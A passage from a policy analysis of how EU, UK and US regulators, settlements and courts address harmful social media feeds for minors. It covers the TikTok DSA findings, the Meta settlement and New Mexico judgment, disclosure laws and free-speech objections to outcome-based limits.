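| Date | Subject | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Addictive design | Turn off infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender |
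| 24 July | Minors' accounts | Show minors' posts by default only to users they have accepted, and keep the posts out of the "For You" feed |
| 6 November | "Rabbit holes" | Rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve controls, test the algorithm regularly |

#### February: addictive design

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission criticises TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised feed. It argues that these features put people on "autopilot" by constantly rewarding them with new videos, and may lead to compulsive use. It says TikTok's assessment disregarded important signs of compulsion, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It also considers TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls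 too time-consuming and difficult to use.

The criticism of TikTok's indicators effectively gives the company two measures for its next assessment, but no threshold. If TikTok reported that 8 per cent of its teenage users were on the app after midnight on school nights, nothing in the DSA or the findings would show whether that was acceptable.

TikTok told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every means available (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

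#### July: minors' accounts

The July findings concern privacy settings. TikTok lets minors make their accounts public, which can expose their posts to anyone on the internet. It can also recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to strangers. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) bases the required changes on the 2025 guidelines. According to *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (2026), a spokesman said the current settings exposed children to grooming and cyberbullying.

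An inspector can check this part of the case without measuring harm, by opening an account as a 14-year-old and seeing what the default is. The remedy is likely to reduce acute harm more than structural harm, because it limits contact with strangers but does little to change what a teenager watches.

#### November: the "For You" feed

The November findings are about structural harm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows. This can harm users, especially minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The press release, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), adds that the system treats repeated viewing of weight-loss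 videos as a sign of interest.

According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, EU investigators studied some 20,000 videos with help from psychiatrists, psychologists and design specialists. They deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. Officials said they also had internal documents and data, and didn't need the exact algorithm. They called the case the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

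They found TikTok's safeguards unconvincing because dispersion does not reduce repetition enough and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Tapping "not interested" stops working after a while because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they have asked to see less of.

TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works, and pointed to its safety record and the control it gives users. Dittmer (2026) notes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the Commission's findings closely match research by Amnesty International, in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Such tests show that the feed can do this, but they don't measure how many children it happens to or how the videos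 affect them.

#### Status and possible fine

All three sets of findings were still preliminary in early December 2026. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can adopt a non-compliance decision with a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could challenge that decision in court.

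The maximum fine depends on whether the 6 per cent limit applies to the turnover of TikTok or of its parent company, ByteDance. Stokel-Walker uses ByteDance's turnover. The company reportedly hoped to earn as much as $186 billion in 2025, and 6 per cent of that would be about $11 billion. Other accounts refer to TikTok's own turnover, which would give a lower maximum. Martin reports that neither company publishes its global revenue.

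TikTok could also settle, as it did in December 2025, when it ended another part of the investigation by making binding commitments about its public archive of advertisements. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency*, these include showing the full content of each advertisement and updating the archive faster. Anyone can check whether TikTok keeps these commitments, but a commitment to reduce rabbit holes would need a numerical target before anyone could check it.

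### What evidence would show that the risk is low enough

Isola considers a measure against rabbit holes effective if it reduces how often and for how long people get harmful sequences of recommendations. That is a better test than counting removals or the tools a platform has adopted, but someone still has to decide what counts as a harmful sequence. Suppose a 14-year-old watches 200 videos in an evening and 80 are about weight loss, mostly in runs of ten. If TikTok spaced them out so that she never got two in a row, the number of runs would fall to zero, but she would still see 80 videos about weight loss. A limit would therefore have to cover the total over a day or week as well as the length of runs.

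TikTok could measure both from its logs. Suppose 4 per cent of teenagers see more than 50 such videos a week. A test that could rule out a rise of 0.2 percentage points would then need about 119,000 users per arm, by the sample-size formula used earlier. Because the test would not rely on a survey, people in a low mood could not skew the result by failing to respond.

TikTok has already had a suitable comparison group. Martin reports that the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10 per cent of its users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death shows why a company should not withhold a safeguard from teenagers for long to measure its effect, though it does not prove that the missing changes would have saved him. Since exposure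 changes as soon as the feed does, TikTok could introduce a safeguard to users in random order over a few weeks and compare those who have it with those still waiting.

Reducing exposure does not necessarily reduce harm. A lonely teenager may find comfort in videos by others who feel the same, and a crude filter could remove these along with the ones that make her feel worse. To show an effect on mental health, TikTok would need to ask random groups of users about their mood, which takes longer and needs far more people than measuring exposure. The Commission can find a breach without proving such an effect, because the DSA concerns risks and how carefully a company has assessed them.

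Article 38 of the DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, which could serve as a reference feed. A regulator could ask TikTok to assign some users to it at random and show that the personalised feed causes no more than a set margin of harm above what this feed does, though the margin would still be a political choice.

The Commission proposes changes to TikTok's design rather than a limit on an outcome. It can check whether TikTok has stopped using viewing time to recommend videos, and stopping could help people who linger on videos they dislike. But TikTok could still learn from likes and repeat visits what holds a person's attention, and someone with an eating disorder may openly ask for weight-loss videos. The feed could still do harm after these changes, so the Commission's recommendation that TikTok test the algorithm regularly matters at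 least as much. That recommendation does not specify a result that TikTok would have to achieve.

Officials also keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. They could still publish a threshold, just as a restaurant knows the temperature at which it must store meat without knowing when the inspector will come.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also relies on risk assessments, but applies to services of every size. A service that children are likely to use must assess the risk to each age group of children separately, and must repeat the assessment before any significant change to its design. The assessment must cover the effects of algorithms and of features such as autoplay that increase how much children use the service. The Act's definition of harm includes harm from the way content reaches people, for example when they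 receive it repeatedly.

Ofcom, which regulates online safety, turns these duties into codes of practice. Its children's code asks services that pose a significant risk to children to keep material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and to make some other harmful content less prominent. The law treats a company that follows the code's measures as having complied with the corresponding duties. This gives companies more certainty than the DSA does, but a company can comply without showing that children are better off.

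Ofcom comes closest to a guardrail metric in its code on illegal content. Under the code, certain higher-risk services should collect safety metrics when they test changes to their recommender systems, to show whether a change would expose users to more illegal content. Ofcom doesn't specify how large an increase is acceptable. If views of illegal content rose from 10 to 11 in every 100,000, the company would have to decide whether the increase was too large. The metrics also wouldn't show a rise in lawful videos about dieting or despair.

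Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act does not require a yearly independent audit, as the DSA does, but Ofcom can order an expert's report on a particular company. Surveys such as the Molly Rose Foundation's give outsiders a rough idea of whether exposure is falling, but they cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes.

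### Do standards develop, or do platforms set their own?

Open-ended duties are defensible because a marketplace, a search engine and a video app carry different risks, and legislators in 2022 could not have chosen a good threshold for each. Any threshold they chose might soon have been outdated or easy to game. A regulator can start with a general duty and make it more specific as it learns from cases.

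The Commission published its guidelines on the protection of minors in 2025 and then used them as a benchmark when it opened an investigation of Snapchat, according to EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act*. Companies now compare themselves with the guidelines in their assessments, and the Commission relied on them again in its July findings against TikTok.

The Commission has also started to treat a lack of progress as evidence of failure. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements, which had received billions of views in the EU. The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A company that reports the same level of risk every year can therefore expect questions, which could tempt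 it to report a lower level.

Critics reply that, in the meantime, each platform decides what counts as success. TikTok chose which category to rate, what evidence to base the rating on and how much repetition to tolerate. The assessments also may not improve with practice. *From First to Second Iteration*, a report by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change between the first two rounds in how platforms dealt with risks to public debate and elections.

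Dittmer argues that the DSA puts regulators at a disadvantage because they have to prove a breach without having first set clear standards. She wants binding rules on design and wants companies to have to prove that they comply. A non-inferiority test would also shift the burden of proof toward companies.

The present approach is slow. Almost 33 months passed between the opening of the TikTok case and the findings on rabbit holes, long enough for ten of Lubin and Gilbert's quarterly assessments. Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases took a year or more after preliminary findings, so a decision in the TikTok case could come nearly four years after it opened.

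So far, cases and guidelines have set much clearer standards for settings than for effects. Companies know roughly what a minor's default account should look like, but not how many sad videos in a row are too many. The Commission could change this without a new law by putting a measure and a margin into guidelines under Article 35, or by explaining in a final decision on TikTok what level of repetition would have been acceptable. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has suggested that long holdout experiments should become a leading tool for assessing and reducing risk under Articles 34 and 35.

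The Commission has instead proposed another design rule in its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. But according to Stray, no large platform has ranked by engagement alone for about a decade, so a company might satisfy the rule by giving a survey answer a tiny weight in an otherwise unchanged formula.

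## What American settlements, judgments and laws require

The United States has no federal law like the DSA, so the most detailed American rules for feeds come from lawsuits. The largest of these ended on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the Oakland trial. Meta settled with four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Texas made a separate agreement, which brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The other state outside the multistate settlement was presumably New Mexico, which had won its own judgment against Meta 20 days earlier.

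Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement as a consent judgment the same day. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) describes her order as final. A consent judgment gives an agreement between the parties the force of a court order, so the states can ask the judge to enforce it without filing a new lawsuit.

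### Payments that depend on competitors

Under its teen social media settlement, Meta will pay up to about $17.1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that $12 billion is guaranteed and that states can spend it on purposes such as after-school programmes and youth mental health. The payments run for ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Spread evenly, the guaranteed part would be $1.2 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

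Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under "substantively equivalent obligations" towards teenagers and take on comparable payments. In that case Meta must also lengthen its overnight block and tighten its daily time limit.

Meta has nevertheless urged two of these rivals to accept the same rules. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". If Meta is sincere, it must expect to gain more from equal rules than it would lose from the extra payments and stricter limits. But Meta loses nothing by asking if its rivals refuse, so the appeal is weak evidence of what it would give up.

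Neither the guaranteed $12 billion that Meta owes nor the contingent $5 billion depends on how teenagers fare, including whether depression among them rises or falls. The states could have tied the $5 billion to a measured effect on teenagers, which would have given Meta a financial reason to find out which changes work.

### The duties and their numbers

The table gives the settlement's main numerical terms, apart from the payments.

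| Term | Number | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook | Two hours a day | Time on Meta's apps |
| Product changes | Within six months | How soon Meta acts |
| Age assurance | Within a year, at set levels of accuracy | Errors in sorting users by age |
| Independent audit | Five years | How long outsiders check |
| Committee of attorneys general | At most six offices | Who oversees the audit |

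Most of the other duties concern specific features. Meta must block teenagers from the apps overnight by default, mute notifications during school hours, hide like and reaction counts by default, and prompt them to take breaks. It must also remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or change skin tone, according to the Illinois Attorney General. Meta had resisted several similar changes for years, including hiding like counts.

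None of these terms limits an effect on users, such as lost sleep or a worse mood. The daily limit comes closest, because it restricts how long a teenager can use the product. It may reduce harm from long sessions, but it doesn't change what the feed shows in the first two hours, which ranking largely determines.

The limit also covers only Meta's apps. In Bradford, 12- to 15-year-olds reported spending an average of about three and a half hours a day on social media. A girl who divides that time into 90 minutes on TikTok, an hour on YouTube and an hour on Instagram never reaches Meta's limit. If she spends it all on Instagram, she loses 90 minutes there but can spend them on TikTok instead.

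Teenagers will also be able to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that being able to turn off algorithmic feeds would help combat compulsive use. The option will probably help teenagers who use it, but only about two in 1,000 teenagers took up features like Take a Break while Instagram left them off by default.

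#### The accuracy of age checks

Every protection for teenagers depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Within a year, Meta must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults accurately enough to meet the settlement's thresholds. These thresholds resemble an explicit goal because they have a measure, a required level and a date, but they apply to software rather than to a harm.

An accuracy threshold can mislead if it combines different kinds of error. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers and the rest to adults.

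| System | Teenagers it protects | Adults it restricts by mistake | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates each user's age | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 94.5% |
| Treats everybody as an adult | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% |

The second system would pass an overall threshold of 90 per cent even though it protects nobody. Separate thresholds for teenagers and adults prevent this. Even with the first system, a third of the 135 restricted accounts belong to adults. The ten teenagers it misses may include those most determined to avoid the limits, who are probably among the heaviest users. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement would test how well age estimation works and how companies settle disputes about mistakes.

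### What the auditor can see and do

A bipartisan committee of attorneys general oversees the settlement and chooses an independent auditor together with Meta. This is better than letting the platform arrange its audit alone, as the DSA permits, but Meta can still block a candidate it considers too strict.

The auditor has very broad access to Meta's staff and systems, raw and aggregated data, and internal documents and messages, as far as the auditor needs them to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor identifies a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

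In financial auditing, a "material weakness" is a flaw in a company's controls that could let a serious error in its accounts go unnoticed. If the settlement uses the term in a similar sense, a failure to carry out a duty would qualify. For example, if the two-hour limit reset whenever a teenager reinstalled the app, that would be a flaw in a required control, and Meta would have to fix it. But if the limit worked and the auditor found that teenagers felt no better because the feed showed them the same distressing posts in less time, the auditor could recommend a change to the ranking, and Meta could decline.

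The Illinois Attorney General says the auditor will evaluate the "implementation and efficacy" of the terms. Efficacy could mean that the limit keeps teenagers off Instagram after two hours, or that they sleep longer as a result. Only the second is an effect on users, and the settlement's main terms don't specify how large it should be.

Meta has until late February 2027 to make the product changes, which gives it an unusual chance to measure their effect. It could make them for randomly chosen American teenagers in November and for the rest in February, and survey both groups in January. If 13 per cent of those still waiting reported a bad experience in the past week, about 56,000 answers per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of half a percentage point. Once every American teenager has the changes, that comparison will no longer be possible. The auditor could then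 compare American teenagers with those in countries where Meta had not made the changes, but the two groups would differ in many other ways.

The public may not see the results anyway. Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, welcomed independent verification of Meta's statements. But he told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Under the DSA, by contrast, platforms publish their audits with some parts removed. The settlement also ended early a trial that was due to last through October, so internal documents the states had yet to present may stay secret. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits, which could reveal more.

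### Too weak, or too strict?

Some critics think the settlement does not address the main problem. King pointed out that infinite scroll remains. Bejar, who testified in the trial, warned parents and officials not to treat the agreement as an "all clear". Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, objected to the settlement's reliance on parental controls when the default algorithm is still designed to keep children on the apps. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls for more action on the data practices behind the harm.

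These objections mostly call for further design changes. A company could satisfy King by replacing infinite scroll with a button for the next page, but teenagers might still use the app all night. A limit on measured harm would let Meta choose the design, and the measurements would show whether it had helped.

Calvert observes that a settlement is a compromise and rarely satisfies advocacy groups. The states gave up the chance of a larger award and stricter orders in return for changes that start within months. By settling, they may have avoided an appeal like the one Meta promised after the New Mexico judgment.

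The settlement may also go too far. Its two-hour limit treats all use alike, whether a teenager is comparing her body with other people's or talking to a friend who has moved away. The loss could be serious for some teenagers. The judge in New Mexico found that social media helps members of marginalised groups find support, especially when they lack a safe community offline. An isolated gay teenager may get most of his support through an app he can no longer use at night.

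Age checks also affect adults, because those whom the software mistakes for teenagers may have to submit an identity document or a face scan to use their accounts normally. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed mandatory age verification because it threatens privacy and anonymity. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to shift the whole industry towards strict age verification, and might succeed.

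A survey could help with this dispute if it measured teenagers' loneliness and support as well as their distress. Separate results for isolated teenagers would show whether the limit had taken away something they needed.

### New Mexico's judgment

New Mexico took Meta to trial instead of settling. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the two stages of the case. In March a jury decided that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young users. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In May Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance.

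A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as public health or safety. The usual remedy is abatement, which means reducing the harmful condition itself. Public nuisance is therefore one of the few American legal doctrines suited to structural harm. The state did not have to trace each teenager's depression to a particular post, and the judge could consider the effect on the whole population.

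#### An estimate of harm to a population

Zachary Ward, one of the state's experts, estimated the size of that effect by combining a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students with findings from the medical literature, allowing for other influences that the survey recorded. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21 per cent of all those with a concern. The two figures imply that almost half of the age group had a concern (0.10 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.48).

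This is much the same quantity as H_g(π), the harm to a population, except that Ward compared social media with none instead of comparing two feeds. His estimate depends on how well the survey captured other causes of distress, including any unhappiness that led children to go online more. It also covers every platform, whereas the judge required Meta to abate only its own contribution to the nuisance. He accepted that other companies shared the blame, and cited figures showing that 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 50 per cent used Instagram.

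The judge found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis, and that Meta's published prevalence figures did not adequately inform the public of the risks. He reasoned partly that users would struggle to find the figures, because in the app they have to open a menu, then the help section, then the community guidelines. He also relied on an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, apparently the co-author of *Accountability Infrastructure*, who testified that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. The court thus accepted the distinction between rule-breaking content and what users experience.

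#### What the judge ordered

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, bringing the total with the earlier penalty to $942 million. Source NM reports that $420 million of the fund is for treating the harm. FOX Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* lists safety measures for the next five years, including restrictions on notifications, tighter controls on adults who contact minors, safeguards for AI chatbots and better review of reports about child sexual abuse. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* also reports mandatory warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18.

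Ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, half as much again as the settlement allows. The period matters as well as the total:

| Pattern of use over 30 days | Total | Settlement: two hours a day | New Mexico: 90 hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ hours every day | 45 hours | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| 2½ hours every day | 75 hours | Exceeds it daily | Within the limit |
| 8 hours on each of ten days | 80 hours | Exceeds it on ten days | Within the limit |
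| Nearly 5 hours every day | 145 hours | Exceeds it daily | Exceeds it after about 19 days |

In New Mexico, the top 1 per cent of teenagers by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day, which is close to the figure in the last row. The state's limit would mainly affect users like these and would do little to stop a teenager from staying up until dawn at the weekend.

Like the settlement, the reported measures prescribe features and set no threshold for an effect, although the court had seen figures that could have supported one. A Meta presentation from August 2022 stated that 18.3 per cent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used it so late that they were probably losing sleep. If the first rate applied to the roughly 195,000 teenagers who used Instagram in New Mexico in March 2024, about 36,000 of them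 showed such signs. The judge could have ordered Meta to reduce the share showing such signs to, say, 12 per cent within two years, with the method of measurement fixed in advance. The late-night figure would have been a worse target, because an overnight block would lower it even if the same teenagers stayed awake on YouTube.

Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms, testified that Meta could rank posts differently by building safety and well-being more closely into what its ranking optimises, asking users more often what they value, and measuring value over the long run. He had found that Meta usually ran very short experiments. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court cites this evidence to show that ranking for engagement is a choice. Judge Biedscheid also wrote that his remedy should not make Meta's platforms uncompetitive or unworkable, which may help explain why the reported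 measures concentrate on the features around the feed.

#### Monitoring and appeal

New Mexico had asked for an independent monitor. News From The States reports that Meta's obligations to the fund last five years and include written reports every six months on the fund's status and progress. The state's Department of Justice calls this period "supervised reform". Reports on a fund can count the people who received treatment without measuring whether fewer teenagers needed it.

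Meta said it would appeal. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the process to take months or years and planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. The safety measures apply only to children in New Mexico and, according to PBS, have no deadline.

In October Meta lost a separate case in the same state over statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. A jury found almost 43.9 million violations, which at $5,000 each would have cost $219 billion. The judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The reduced penalty is still more than Meta agreed to pay all the states in the child-safety settlement. Penalties for misleading statements punish companies for the gap between what they know and what they tell the public. A company can close that gap by publishing more of its research, or by making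 fewer claims and doing less research.

### Laws that would reveal experiments and ranking goals

Minnesota has gone furthest in requiring disclosure. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, took effect on 1 July 2025. The act requires platforms to explain, among other things, how they assess users' opinions of content quality and how they use those opinions in ranking. Platforms must also describe product experiments on 1,000 or more users, including the results.

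Platforms have to disclose how each version of the product changed people's viewing of certain content, such as posts that users consider low in quality or that break the platform's rules. Had the law applied to Facebook's 2020 experiment with posts "bad for the world", the public would have learned how much less objectionable content the stronger version showed, but Facebook wouldn't have had to find out whether anyone felt better. If platforms also had to publish the drop in sessions, outsiders could calculate trade-offs like the ones Facebook's managers weighed.

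Large platforms test so many changes that a complete list could overwhelm its readers. A regulator or researcher would need a summary of which experiments affected the most people and which changes the company launched despite a bad result.

A group of U.S. senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and again in 2023, but neither bill became law. The 2023 version would have let researchers obtain internal data for projects approved by the National Science Foundation and required platforms to disclose information about their ranking algorithms. Researchers could then have checked a company's results, but the bill, like Article 40 of the DSA, would not have required any company to meet a limit.

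Disclosure laws also face legal difficulties. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, because it considered such reports compelled opinions on controversial subjects. A law that requires platforms to report the number of users in an experiment and the change in their sleep is easier to defend, because those are facts. Minnesota's questions about low-quality content fall somewhere between fact and opinion.

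### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. Companies have used it to challenge many state social media laws, arguing mainly that choosing and arranging posts is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does. A state therefore can't make a platform change its mix of posts to achieve a balance of opinions the state prefers. The court did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards.

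A law's chance of surviving a free-speech challenge often depends on whether it targets the content of speech. If it does, the government has to show that the law is narrowly designed for a compelling purpose, and few laws meet that test. A content-neutral law need only serve an important purpose without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), an appeals court let most of California's law on "addictive feeds" for minors stand for now, but blocked the law's rule on like counts because that rule singled out a particular kind of content.

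Meta has now agreed to hide like counts from teenagers anyway. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking the court to approve the settlement, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate design. This goes too far, because a company may agree to terms that a government couldn't have imposed, and the judge did not have to decide the constitutional question to approve the settlement.

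#### Is a limit on effects neutral?

A limit on measured harm appears to avoid the problem because it doesn't single out any topic or opinion, and the company can choose how to meet it. If a feed raises the rate of bad experiences too much, the company might send fewer notifications, show less repetition or change the weights. Lubin and Gilbert's version would not restrict any speech for a product that passed.

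But a limit on a platform's effect on mood may not count as neutral even if it treats all posts alike, because it depends on how people react to what they read. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court rejected a parade fee that varied with the expected cost of protecting marchers from hostile crowds. It held that listeners' reactions are not a neutral basis for regulating speech. A platform could argue that a depression score measures such a reaction.

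Defenders of the limit could reply that the fee in *Forsyth County* penalised speakers for an unpopular message, whereas the limit compares two ways of arranging the same posts without silencing anyone who posted them. This is a real difference, but if ranking is the platform's own speech, the limit penalises the platform for its audience's response. The question the Supreme Court left open in *Moody* could settle this dispute, because the more a ranking merely predicts clicks, the harder it is for a company to call it a message.

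A neutral limit could also burden some kinds of speech much more than others. When Stray and colleagues added credible news to people's feeds, users reported worse experiences. A company that had to keep bad experiences below a threshold might therefore show teenagers less news about wars and disasters, even though no law required it to. American courts tolerate some such side effects from neutral rules, but they would be less forgiving if a legislature had chosen the measure because it expected that result.

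The reply is therefore stronger for some harms than for others. Lost sleep depends largely on when and how long people use an app, so a limit on it has little to do with what anyone posts. The reply is weaker for depression, since the content of a feed may be part of the cause. Political speech often aims to change how much people distrust institutions or how hostile they are towards a party, so a court would have good reason to treat a limit on either effect as a limit on speech.
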